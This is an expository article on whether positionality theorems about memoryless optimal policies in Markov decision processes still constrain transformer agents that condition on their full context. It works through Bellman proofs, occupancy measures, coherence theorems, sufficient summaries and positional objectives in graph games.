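# Do theorems about memoryless optimal policies say anything about agents that condition on their whole history?

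## Policies, histories and what a positionality theorem claims

An agent that acts over time can base each choice on everything it has seen and done so far, or only on its current situation. A positionality theorem guarantees that, for every decision problem in a given class, at least one of the best ways of acting depends only on the current state. *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (Ohlmann, 2023) traces the study of such memory requirements back to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games in the 1950s. The theorems matter in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, because they reduce the number of ways of acting that an algorithm has to search. It is less clear how they apply to agents built from large language models, because such an agent acts on the full text of its past.

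### The decision process and its policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, transition probabilities and a probability for each starting state. At each step the agent observes the current state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

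The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of how the agent reached that state. The *world state* is a condition of the environment that satisfies this assumption.

The agent's score is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. Because chance affects the rewards, the goal is to maximise the expected return.

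A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it takes the history (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), which is everything the agent has observed and done up to now, and assigns a probability to each action. Three classes of policy matter here:

- A *history-dependent* policy may use the whole history.
- A *Markov* policy may use the current state and the number of the time step.
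- A *positional* policy may use the current state only. Textbooks also call it stationary or memoryless.

Every positional policy is also a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is also a history-dependent policy whose output does not vary with most of the history. A policy in any of these classes is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on a single action.

How much memory a policy needs depends on how the modeller defines the states. Grand-Clément gives an example with problems that end at a fixed deadline. One modeller may use the same states in every period, while another gives each period its own copy of every state. Both describe the same problem, but a Markov policy in the first model is a positional policy in the second, because each copy of a state already includes the time.

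### Two doors and one room

Suppose an agent enters a room through a randomly selected door, the front door with probability 0.6 and the side door with probability 0.4. In the room, the agent picks prize A or prize B, and the episode ends. A prize's value does not depend on the door. "In the room" is therefore a single world state that the agent can reach by two different histories. This is called *merging*.

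A positional policy makes one choice, so there are two deterministic positional policies: always A and always B. A history-dependent policy can choose separately for each door, which gives four deterministic policies, including the two positional ones.

| Policy | After the front door | After the side door | Positional? | Chance of prize A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | Yes | 1 |
| Always B | B | B | Yes | 0 |
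| A from the front, B from the side | A | B | No | 0.6 |
| B from the front, A from the side | B | A | No | 0.4 |

Knowing the time would not help, because the agent always chooses at the same step.

Let prize A be worth a and prize B be worth b. A policy that ends with prize A with probability p has an expected reward of pa + (1 − p)b, apart from a discount that is the same for all policies. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 1 or p = 0, and a positional policy achieves each of those values of p. So some positional policy is optimal whatever the prizes are worth. If a and b are equal, the expected reward is the same for every p, and all four policies are optimal.

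### The standard theorem and its proof

The general result is that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return has an optimal policy that is deterministic and positional. From every starting state, this policy's expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the fundamental theorem, since it lets one restrict the search for an optimum to memoryless policies. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, says the result should surprise students because a policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as policies that can randomise, change over time and use the whole past.

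The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation, a condition on a list of numbers V(s), one for each state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The bracket is the value of taking action a now and collecting V from the next step on, and V(s) must equal the largest of these values over all actions a.

First, the equation has exactly one solution. Its right-hand side turns any guess at the values into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd. Repeating the operation therefore makes all guesses converge to a single list of values V.

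Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a deterministic positional policy. With these actions filled in, the Bellman equation becomes the equation for that policy's value, which equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. This equation also has only one solution, so the policy earns exactly V(s) from each state s.

It remains to show that no rival policy does better, however much memory it uses. Grand-Clément considers any rival policy and any history ending in state sₜ. Suppose the rival takes one more action and then receives V(sₜ₊₁) in place of all later rewards. Its expected total is an average of the brackets for state sₜ, weighted by the rival's action probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest bracket, which is V(sₜ). Chaining this inequality from step 0 to step H shows that the rival's expected discounted rewards up to H, plus γ to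 the power H + 1 times the expected value of V at step H + 1, come to at most V(s₀). This last term tends to zero as H grows, so the rival's return is at most V(s₀).

The last step uses the Markov assumption. Rewards and transition odds depend only on the current state and action, so the rival's history can change the weights but not the brackets. If prize A were worth more to an agent that had come by the front door, the history would change the brackets too, and the argument would fail for a policy that conditions only on being "in the room".

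*The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of online lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, instead handles history-dependent policies through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of all rewards r(s, a), each multiplied by its entry in this measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return. For any policy, even a history-dependent one, and any distribution over starting states, some positional policy has the same occupancy measure. In each state, that positional policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's entry for that state.

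In the two-door example, the policy "A from the front, B from the side" takes prize A 60 per cent of the time. A positional policy that ignores the door and picks A with probability 0.6 has the same occupancy in the room. The two policies therefore have the same expected return whatever rewards the prizes carry, although only the first responds to the door. This match holds only for the given odds of the doors. If the agent came by the front door nine times in ten, the positional substitute would have to pick A with probability 0.9. The lecture notes give the general caution that the substitute depends on the starting distribution, and that a single memoryless policy cannot always reproduce a history-dependent policy's value from every state at once.

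Occupancy measures also explain why the optimum can be deterministic. Grand-Clément shows that the possible measures fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and that each corner is the measure of a deterministic positional policy. The expected return is a linear function on this solid, so it reaches its maximum at some corner. The straight line from p = 0 to p = 1 in the room is the simplest case.

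### An existence claim

The theorem has the form "some optimal policy is positional". Other optimal policies may depend on the history, and the belief that every optimal policy is positional is the first misconception Grand-Clément warns against. Any policy that picks a maximising action at each state it visits is optimal. Where several actions attain the maximum, the policy may use the history to choose among them. For example, when the two prizes are equally good, an agent that takes A after the front door and B after the side door loses nothing. *The Fundamental Theorem* observes that such ties "can be extremely common" and are easy to create by duplicating an action under a new name, which gives two best actions wherever the original was best.

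Optimality also leaves open what a policy does in states it never reaches. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent moves from a start to one of two intermediate states, and from there to a good end or a bad one. The first action determines the intermediate state, and repeating that action leads to the good end, while switching leads to the bad one. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" are therefore both optimal, although each would fail in the intermediate state it never enters. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions at every state ends badly half the time. Grand-Clément therefore thinks it improper to speak of "the" optimal policy, and reserves *uniformly optimal* for policies that do best from every possible start.

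The theorem also doesn't cover learning. It is stated in terms of states, actions, rewards and probabilities, and doesn't involve training data, a starting model or the procedure that adjusts the model. Classical algorithms such as policy iteration return positional policies because they are designed to. Policy iteration only moves from one deterministic positional policy to a better one. A training method that searches a wider class of policies has no such built-in restriction.

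A related literature studies games on graphs, in which two players move a token along coloured edges for ever. An objective is the set of infinite colour sequences with which the first player wins. Bouyer, Casares and colleagues (2022), in *Half-Positional Objectives Recognized by Deterministic Büchi Automata*, call an objective half-positional, or positional for the first player, if on every such graph that player has an optimal strategy whose moves depend only on the token's current position. Theorems that an objective is half-positional have the same form as the theorem for decision processes. They fix an objective and guarantee the first player at least one optimal memoryless strategy on every graph.

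### A transformer agent as a function of its context

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. An agent built on such a model writes text, some of which consists of tool calls, for instance to run a program or open a web page. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments in which developers train and test these agents. It counts tool calls as actions and their results as observations. Because the agent usually cannot observe the world state directly, the survey defines the agent's policy as a map from the whole history to probabilities over actions, which is a history-dependent policy in the terms introduced above.

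For a transformer agent, the history is the untruncated context, meaning every token the agent has received or produced so far. As long as the network's weights don't change, its action probabilities are a fixed function of that context. This claim may seem too strong, because other things clearly happen inside and around a running agent.

To produce a new token, the network's attention mechanism needs two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer. The network computes these vectors as it processes text, and most software keeps them in a store called the key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this cache, which looks like a memory separate from the text, as a way to save time by using more storage, since the program reuses vectors that it could compute again.

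The cached keys and values are deterministic functions of the residual stream, the running vector that the network maintains for each token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports reconstructing the keys and values from this stream without error in six models from four families. The residual stream is itself computed from the tokens and their positions using fixed weights, so deleting the cache and recomputing it slows the agent down but doesn't change its choices.

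Randomness adds no hidden memory either. The network computes probabilities, and a random draw then selects the token. Two runs from the same context can therefore diverge, but the result of a draw persists only as a token in the context. Suppose someone asks the agent to think of a random number and keep it secret. Unless the agent writes a number down somewhere, it keeps no number, and when the person later asks for it, the network computes the probability of each answer from the text alone. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from step to step, could in principle draw a number at random and keep it in that state without writing it down.

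Files and notes differ in that they last and the agent can write them. Under Li and colleagues' accounting, writing a file is an action that changes the environment, so the file's contents become part of the world state. They can influence the agent's later choices only when the agent opens the file or a program inserts the contents into its context, at which point they become an observation and part of the history. An agent with a large archive of notes is still a function of its context, and the archive is part of its environment.

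If such an agent enters the room with the two prizes, and a line of text in its context records which door it used, then it faces the choice in one of two contexts, and the network can assign a different probability to prize A in each. The agent can therefore follow any of the four policies in the table, or any randomised version of them. But we could equally define the state as the context. The room would then count as two states, one for each door, and all four policies would be positional by definition.

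If we treat the whole history as the state, does the theorem still have any content for agents that condition on their whole history? If it does, does the existence of an optimal memoryless policy constrain the policy that training produces?

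## The case that the theorems become empty

If the context counts as the state, every policy is positional, so a guarantee that some optimal policy is positional excludes nothing. The argument applies to any decision process, not just to language models, because anyone can treat histories as states.

### Unfolding a process into a tree

Take a Markov decision process and write last(h) for the state in which a history h ends. The *history-augmented process* is a second decision process with the following parts:

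- Its states are the histories h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₜ) of the original process. It starts in the one-state history (s₀), with the probability that the original process gives to s₀.
- Taking action a in state h appends a and the next original state s′ to the history. The new state is (h, a, s′) with probability P(s′ | last(h), a).
- The reward for taking a in h is r(last(h), a), which the new process inherits from the old one, and the discount factor stays the same.

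This process satisfies the Markov assumption, since h contains everything that has happened. A positional policy for it assigns action probabilities to each history, and so does a history-dependent policy for the original process. The two kinds of policy therefore match one to one, so every policy for the original process is positional in the new one, however much memory it uses. Matching policies earn the same return.

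Extra memory is also useless in the new process. An agent's earlier states are just the beginnings of its current state h, and it can work out the time by counting the actions in h. History-dependent, Markov and positional policies are therefore the same class, so "some optimal policy is positional" means only that some policy is optimal.

That remaining claim isn't quite trivial, because an agent with infinitely many actions would have no best action if the nth paid 1 − 1/n. With finitely many actions and bounded rewards, the argument from the Bellman equation still works even though there are infinitely many histories. It shows that an optimal policy exists and that at least one optimal policy doesn't randomise, but neither result is about memory.

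The theorem also no longer narrows the search for an optimal policy when applied to the history-augmented process. A process with two states and two actions has four deterministic positional policies, so the theorem reduces the search to those four. Over its first three decisions, the same process has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 possible histories, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, deterministic ways to make those decisions. The theorem rules out none of them in the history-augmented process, where each history is a state.

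The reason is that the states of the new process form a tree branching out from each starting state. Every action makes the history longer, so no state recurs. Each history also has only one possible predecessor, found by deleting the last action and state, so two different paths never merge. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls dynamics *history-injective* if exactly one history leads to each state. His example of dynamics without this property is a robot arm, which can reach the same joint configuration by many motions. History-injective dynamics can include random events, provided that the state records how each one turned out.

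A positional policy assigns the same action, or the same action probabilities, every time the agent is in a given state. This restricts behaviour only if the agent can return to a state or reach it by more than one route. In a tree neither is possible, so a positional policy can set the action or probabilities separately for each history.

In the two-door example, the room splits into one state for each door. Policies can now depend on which door the agent used, but the returns haven't changed. As long as the prizes are worth a and b whichever door the agent used, their ranking is the same in both states, so if a is greater than b, "always A" is still the only optimal policy.

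But separate states can also have different rewards. Suppose prize A is worth 1 after the front door and nothing after the side door, while prize B is worth 1 after the side door and nothing after the front. The policy "A from the front, B from the side" then earns 1, "always A" earns 0.6 on average, "always B" earns 0.4, and the reverse policy earns nothing. These rewards violated the Markov assumption when the room was a single state, and the proof failed, but they satisfy it when histories are the states. The policy that responds to the door is now both positional and the unique optimum. Different rewards would make any of the other three policies the unique optimum.

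In one of Siboni's test tasks, a model writes a string of eight tokens from an alphabet of four and earns a reward if the string starts with A and ends with B, or starts with C and ends with D. The right last token depends on the first, so a good policy has to look back seven tokens. Siboni defines the state as everything written so far, which makes that policy positional.

### A coherence theorem that depends on merging

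The clearest worked case comes from the debate about coherence theorems, which relate the consistency of an agent's choices to the goals those choices could serve. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) consider a deterministic decision process that runs until a final time T. At each step the agent picks an action based on the state and the time, and the action determines the next state. The agent has no memory apart from the state. Only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell treat uniform values as the trivial case.

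Their theorem is that some policies are optimal only for uniform values. Unlike a positionality theorem, which guarantees that an optimal policy of a certain kind exists, it rules out particular behaviour, and an observer can apply it without knowing what the agent values.

In their first example, the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. It therefore ends in the state where it started, although it could have ended in any other. If this policy is optimal, each state must be at least as valuable as every other, so all the values are equal.

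The two doors fit this setting if each door is made a separate state, from which the agent can enter prize room A or prize room B, where the episode ends. If a policy that enters A from the front door and B from the side door is optimal, the first choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second implies that B is worth at least as much as A, so the rooms must be equally valuable. They are the only final states, so the policy is optimal only for uniform values. The policy is positional because the doors are different states, but the theorem still rules it out as optimal for non-uniform values because both doors lead to the same two rooms.

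The general proof extends this comparison to longer processes:

1. Start from the values of the final states and work backwards. The value V[S, t] of state S at time t is the largest V[S′, t + 1] among the states S′ that the agent can reach in the next step. A policy is optimal exactly if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.
2. Suppose that at time t − 1 there are two states from which the agent can reach both A and B, and that the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. As with the doors, V[A, t] must equal V[B, t].
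3. Follow the policy from A to the final state X, and from B to the final state Y. An optimal policy achieves the values V[A, t] and V[B, t], so X and Y must be equally valuable.
4. Chain these equalities. If one pair of inconsistent choices makes X equal to Y and another makes Y equal to Z, all three have the same value. If the chain connects every final state, only uniform values remain.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue for the converse. If the chain leaves at least two groups of final states unconnected, one can rank the groups in an order that agrees with the policy's choices and use the ranks as values. The policy is then optimal for these non-uniform values.

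They add that the result still holds approximately when the policy is slightly suboptimal. If a policy comes within ε of the best outcome from both doors, the values of the two rooms differ by at most ε. The result fails when the agent cannot tell which state it is in, because values for earlier states then no longer make sense.

Step 2 needs two states with shared successors. In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that the theorem becomes trivial if the process always starts in the same place and its graph is a directed tree. At most one path leads to each final state, so an observer can describe any path the agent takes as the best way of reaching the final state where it ends. The authors accepted this. Two states in a tree never share a successor, so no choice can contradict another, and every policy is optimal for some non-uniform values,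 provided that the tree has at least two final states.

Another commenter took the example of the two doors and two prize rooms and wrote the agent's history into the state. "Prize room A, by the front door" and "prize room A, by the side door" became separate final states. The commenter gave an extra value of 3 to histories in which the agent had gone straight ahead, and the best policy then entered A from the front and B from the side. The inconsistency disappeared because the two doors no longer led to any common state. The authors confirmed this reading.

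In the theorem, only the final state has value. A commenter also asked whether one could copy an intermediate state into all later states, so that a reward for it would count as part of the final value. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the theorem can accommodate a few intermediate rewards, but that it has substance only across long stretches without any. If the final state contains the full history, its value can depend on every step, and there may be no such stretch. Wentworth and Lorell describe coherence as maximising utility "over some specific stuff". Their theorem therefore has consequences only after someone has specified which differences between final states may count.

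Byrnes didn't conclude that the theorem is empty in practice. He granted that the laws of physics may preserve every detail of the past, in which case a wish never to tell a lie is technically a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. But many different histories lead to outcomes that nobody can tell apart by measurement. An agent that cares about the contents of a ledger on 1 January 2050 can do as it likes for 25 years and then break into the ledger and change it. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent cares about the path it takes and that the ledger is the means of implementing that concern.

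An agent can add tokens to an untruncated context but cannot remove any, so once the contexts of two runs differ, they can never become identical. Byrnes's argument that real processes contain merging paths therefore applies to the world in which the agent acts, but not if the state is the context.

### Histories as states in work on language-model agents

Researchers who train language-model agents often define the state this way. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, call it the "context-as-state convention". Agents commonly add each observation, action and piece of reasoning to a text and choose the next action from all of it. Chittepu and colleagues call the full history "sufficient by construction", because the agent has not deliberately discarded anything. They regard this sufficiency as trivial and look for smaller states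 that preserve an agent's performance.

The formal definitions of state are close to the history-augmented process. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains agents for software engineering, the state is the prompt plus all tool calls and their outputs so far, and each step appends the new action and observation. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) starts from a process whose true state the agent cannot observe and defines a "decision state" as the current observation plus the interaction history.

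The appendix to *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) explains that standard agents treat the full history as the state, and that the resulting process is Markov because the history contains all the past information available to the agent. This makes the convention attractive. It holds in every environment, however strongly the distant past affects the present, so the Markov property of histories gives no information about any particular environment. In the standard theorem, the Markov property is a substantial assumption because it can fail if the modeller leaves something important out of the state. Using the full history as the state guarantees the property, but the theorem then no longer restricts memory.

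The same definition works for single tokens. *Hista and Numca* (2026), on estimating values in reinforcement learning for language models, takes the state to be the prompt and all tokens written so far, and the action to be the next token, with no discounting. Transitions are deterministic, the agent fully observes the state, and a reward arrives only when the text ends, so the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem hold. Byrnes's condition also holds, because two different token sequences never become the same sequence. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any policy for a model that writes an answer to a given prompt.

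The tree is also useful in training. Common methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) use data collected with an old policy to improve a new one. The two policies visit states at different rates, and correcting for this exactly requires the ratio of those rates. In general, many histories contribute to each rate. In a tree, only one history leads to each state, and Siboni shows that the transition probabilities therefore cancel. The ratio is then the product, over the earlier steps, of the new policy's probability for the chosen action divided by the old policy's. He includes agents with tools, since their contexts record whatever the tools return.

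He, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe a history-augmented process in *SIRI*, a method by which agents learn skills from their own successful runs. But they hold that the context is generally not a sufficient statistic of the hidden environment state, so it doesn't contain all the information one would need about that state. For example, an agent that has opened no drawers has a complete history but still doesn't know which drawer holds the keys.

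This is compatible with the Markov claim, because a history can predict the next history as well as anything else available to the agent, even though it leaves the world state uncertain. The emptiness argument depends only on that prediction. If the agent cannot see the world state, one can average both the reward for an action after history h and the probability of the next observation over the world states that h leaves possible. The histories then form a fully observed decision process, and they are still a tree.

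The training algorithm that He and colleagues build on nevertheless relies on merging. It finds environment states that several runs have visited and compares the actions the runs took there. If histories were the only states, two runs could share a state only if they had been identical up to that point. A researcher who defines the agent's input as its state can therefore still use other states for other purposes.

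### Two limits of the argument

The emptiness argument concerns one way of describing one agent. The results on positional objectives cover all graphs of a given kind, so the argument doesn't make them empty. In one game, the graph has a single position with two loops, one red and one blue, and the player wins if both colours appear infinitely often. A memoryless strategy loses because it takes the same loop for ever, but a strategy that remembers its last move can win by alternating between the loops.

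If we unfold the graph so that each history is its own position, alternating becomes a memoryless strategy, because the position shows which colour came last. The objective still isn't half-positional, because the definition that Bouyer and colleagues use requires an optimal memoryless strategy on every graph, and the graph with one position is still a counterexample. Unfolding only moves the memory from the strategy into the graph. A proof that an objective is half-positional likewise applies to small graphs with many merging paths, where it excludes a great deal. For a transformer agent, the result becomes empty only if we choose to apply it to the tree of contexts.

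The second limit is that real context windows are finite. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a language model that can take in at most K tokens as a Markov chain whose states are the possible windows, with shorter texts padded with blanks. Two histories with the same last K tokens merge into one state, so the model has to treat them alike. Software that edits the context can merge histories much earlier. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, the state is the current content of the context window, and a transition may change the text accumulated there. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, likewise lets a rule construct each new context from the history, so the new context need not preserve all of the old one.

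The size limit alone restores very little of the theorem's content. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, and a positional policy may choose separately in each. If a run fits inside the window and no software edits it, different histories never merge into the same state. An agent that came in by the side door can still base its choice of prize on that if the text records it.

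## The case that the theorems keep their content

If every history is a state, the theorem excludes no policy, but we can still ask which parts of the history are worth using. In the two-door example, an agent whose context records the door can ignore that record and still do as well as any other agent. This claim applies to an agent with complete memory, and it could be false if the prizes' values depended on the door. On this view, such claims are the content of a positionality theorem.

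### When a summary of the history is enough

A summary is a function σ that assigns a value z = σ(h) to each history h. It might return the last state, the last ten observations or the whole history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, study agents that update such a summary at every step and choose actions from it alone. This restriction costs nothing if the summary meets two conditions for every history h and action a:

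- **Reward condition:** E[r | h, a] = r̄(σ(h), a)
- **Transition condition:** P(z′ | h, a) = P̄(z′ | σ(h), a)

Here z′ is the summary after the next step, and r̄ and P̄ are functions of only the current summary and the action. The summary must therefore predict the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. A summary that meets both conditions is a *sufficient summary*, or an "information state" in Sinha and Mahajan's terms. The theorem is that if σ(h) is a sufficient summary, some policy that depends on the history only through σ(h) is optimal among all history-dependent policies.

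To prove this, write down the Bellman equation for the summaries:

W(z) = maxₐ [ r̄(z, a) + γ Σ P̄(z′ | z, a) W(z′) ]

With finitely many summaries, this equation has exactly one solution W, by the same argument as for the standard theorem. The histories have their own Bellman equation, in which o is the next observation and (h, a, o) is the extended history:

V(h) = maxₐ [ E[r | h, a] + γ Σ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o) ]

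The equation's only bounded solution is the optimal value of each history. We can check that V(h) = W(σ(h)) is a solution. By the reward condition, E[r | h, a] equals r̄(σ(h), a). By the transition condition, the sum over observations becomes an average of W over the next summaries z′, weighted by P̄(z′ | σ(h), a). The bracket for history h and action a therefore equals the bracket for summary σ(h) and action a, and the largest value of the bracket over actions is W(σ(h)). So W(σ(h)) solves the equation and is the optimal value of h.

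Two histories with the same summary therefore have the same optimal value and the same best actions. An agent can fix one best action for each summary, and using the rest of the history could not raise its expected return.

The standard theorem is the case where the summary σ(h) is the last state of the history h. In this case, the theorem narrows the search to deterministic positional policies, which it could not do on the tree of histories.

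The transition condition prevents a summary from omitting information that matters only later. Suppose the two prizes are keys, worth nothing in themselves, and the agent next tries its key in a safe. Key A opens the safe for agents that entered by the front door, and key B opens it for the others. No reward in the room depends on the door, so the summary "in the room" meets the reward condition there. If the next summary is "safe open" or "safe shut", its probabilities depend on the door, so the transition condition fails. If the next summary is only "at the safe with key A", the transition condition holds in the room, but the reward condition fails at the safe. To meet both conditions throughout, the summary must therefore record which door the agent used.

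When the agent cannot see the world state, the classic sufficient summary of its history is the belief state, the probability of each possible world state given that history. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. An agent that opened drawer 1 and then drawer 2, and found both empty, has the same belief as one that opened them in the opposite order. Their contexts will always differ, but remembering the order doesn't help if only finding the key matters.

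A sufficient summary need not predict everything the agent will see. If a tool's outputs include a random serial number that affects nothing else, the summary can omit the number and need not predict the next one.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose the transition condition is exact and r̄ differs from the true expected reward by at most ε. The optimal values are then off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), and a policy that picks the best action according to r̄ and P̄ loses at most twice that amount. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

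### How far back an optimal policy has to look

One simple summary is a window of the last n observations and the actions between them. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses such windows to bound the memory an optimal policy needs. The *reward memory length* is the smallest n for which the window predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does. The *transition memory length* is the corresponding number for the next observation. The *policy memory length* is the number of recent observations a policy's choices depend on, however much text it receives.

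Among optimal policies, take one with the shortest memory and call it π*. The bound is:

memory length of π* ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length)

For a process with a discounted return and no deadline, this follows from the sufficient-summary theorem. A window that covers both lengths predicts the next reward and the next observation. It also predicts the next window, because that window consists of the next observation and part of the current window.

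Ni and colleagues point out that in a Markov decision process both lengths are at most 1, which recovers the standard theorem. If the prizes' values depend on the door the agent saw one step before it entered the room, the reward memory length is 2. The agent then needs only its last two observations, even if its context contains a thousand earlier ones.

The bound can be far too high. In the Delayed Catch task, the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. Ni and colleagues estimate that the bound equals the full length of the episode, while an optimal policy needs only the current observation. They analyse a class of such tasks in which the final reward is the sum of one contribution per step, each depending only on that step's state and action. Predicting the final reward requires the whole history. But when the agent chooses an action, the earlier contributions are already fixed and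 add the same amount to every option. So a reward at the end of an episode doesn't by itself make memory useful.

Other tasks do require long memory, and transformers can provide it. Ni and colleagues trained transformer agents that succeeded on a task where the right action depended on an observation up to 1,500 steps earlier. Whether an agent gains anything by using its distant past depends on the task's rewards and transitions, and the agent's architecture doesn't determine it.

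### Policies that no additive reward can separate

The sufficient-summary theorem concerns optimal policies, but every history-dependent policy, even a bad one, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy.

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved an early version for finitely many states and decisions. Their "memoryless" rules may use the time as well as the state, so they are Markov policies in the terms used here. Given any rule and any starting state, they construct a memoryless rule that takes decision k in state j at time t with this probability:

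Dₜ(k | j) = P(decision k at time t | state j at time t)

The right-hand side averages the original rule's choices over all the histories that lead to state j at time t.

Derman and Strauch prove by induction that both rules give every pair of state and decision the same probability at every time. These probabilities agree at time 0 by construction. If they agree at time t − 1, each state has the same probability at time t under both rules, because the transition probabilities depend only on the previous state and decision. The construction then makes the probabilities of the pairs at time t agree as well.

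Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, remove the dependence on time. Write μ(s, a) for the occupancy measure of the original policy and μ(s) for its sum over all actions. Wherever μ(s) is positive, the positional substitute π̃ is:

π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

The proof tracks how often the agent arrives in each state. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. For any policy, with or without memory,

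μ(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(u, a) P(s | u, a),

where the sum runs over all previous states u and actions a. If we replace μ(u, a) by μ(u)π̃(a | u), we get the equation that the substitute's own occupancy has to satisfy. With γ below 1 this equation has only one solution, so the two occupancies, and with them the expected returns, are the same.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the construction with a single state in which one action loops back and another ends the episode. Suppose a policy loops twice and then stops, and γ is 0.9. Its discounted counts are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for looping and 0.81 for stopping, so the substitute loops with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70. With γ = 0.5, that probability would be about 0.86. The substitute has the same occupancy as the original policy, but it may stop at once or continue for a long time, whereas the original always takes exactly three actions.

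Discounting matters here, because without it a positional policy can't always match the long-run frequencies of a policy that uses history. Suppose an agent starts in a state where it can stay or move to a second state, which it can never leave. If it tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to move or stay for good, it spends half its time in each state in the long run, on average over the coin. No positional policy achieves this, because an agent with any fixed positive probability of leaving at each step eventually leaves, and an agent with zero probability never does. Derman and Strauch wanted their result for problems with constraints on such long-run frequencies, which is why they allowed their rules to use the time.

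In the two-door example, the substitute for "A from the front, B from the side" takes A with probability 0.6 after either door. The two policies give these probabilities to each combination of door and prize:

| Door and prize | A from the front, B from the side | A with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Front door, prize A | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Front door, prize B | 0 | 0.24 |
| Side door, prize A | 0 | 0.24 |
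| Side door, prize B | 0.40 | 0.16 |

If the front door also gives a reward f and the side door a reward g, both policies have an expected return of 0.6f + 0.4g + γ(0.6a + 0.4b). Their expected returns are therefore equal for every reward of this additive form.

Door and prize are perfectly correlated under the first policy and uncorrelated under the second. The earlier reward, which is 1 when the prize matches the door, requires the door to be part of the state. With that reward, the expected reward would be 1 for the first policy and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the second.

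With additive rewards, a policy that uses history can also outperform memoryless ones if the agent cares about more than the expected total. In an undiscounted example, the agent enters by the front door with probability 0.6 and by the side door otherwise. The front door gives a reward of 1 and the side door gives 0. Prize A gives 1, while prize B gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. To maximise the expected total, the agent should always take A. If it instead wants the highest chance of a total of at least 2, its choice should depend on the door. Prize A guarantees success after the front door, but only prize B can succeed after the side door. The policy that responds to the door succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 0.6 for "always A" and 0.4 for "always B".

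Here the reward collected so far is enough, so the agent doesn't need to remember the door itself. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the theory of sufficient summaries to preferences about risk, and gives cumulative wealth and the remaining risk budget as examples of what a summary may have to contain. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on the objective.

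### Objectives for which memory never helps

In games on graphs, positionality is a strong property of an objective, because memoryless strategies must suffice on every graph, including those where paths merge.

Suppose the front door is red and the side door is blue, and the room contains a red loop and a blue loop. The player wins by seeing both colours. A player who enters through the red door has to take the blue loop, and one who enters through the blue door has to take the red loop. A memoryless strategy takes the same loop in both cases, so it loses after one of the doors. The objective therefore isn't positional.

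Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka found in 2005 exactly which objectives give both players optimal memoryless strategies on all finite graphs. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory*, restate the result in terms of a ranking of infinite colour sequences. The ranking and its reverse, which the opponent uses, must both have two properties:

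- *Monotone*: if one continuation is strictly better than another after some past, the order is not reversed after any other past.
- *Selective*: a player who can repeat either of two cycles, or leave, gains nothing by mixing the cycles.

The objective of seeing both colours isn't monotone, because the better loop depends on the door. Discounted sums are monotone because a given past adds a fixed amount to the total and multiplies the value of every continuation by the same power of γ, so it doesn't change which continuation is better.

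Gimbert and Zielonka also proved that if memoryless strategies suffice for each player in games where that player makes all the choices, they suffice when the two players compete.

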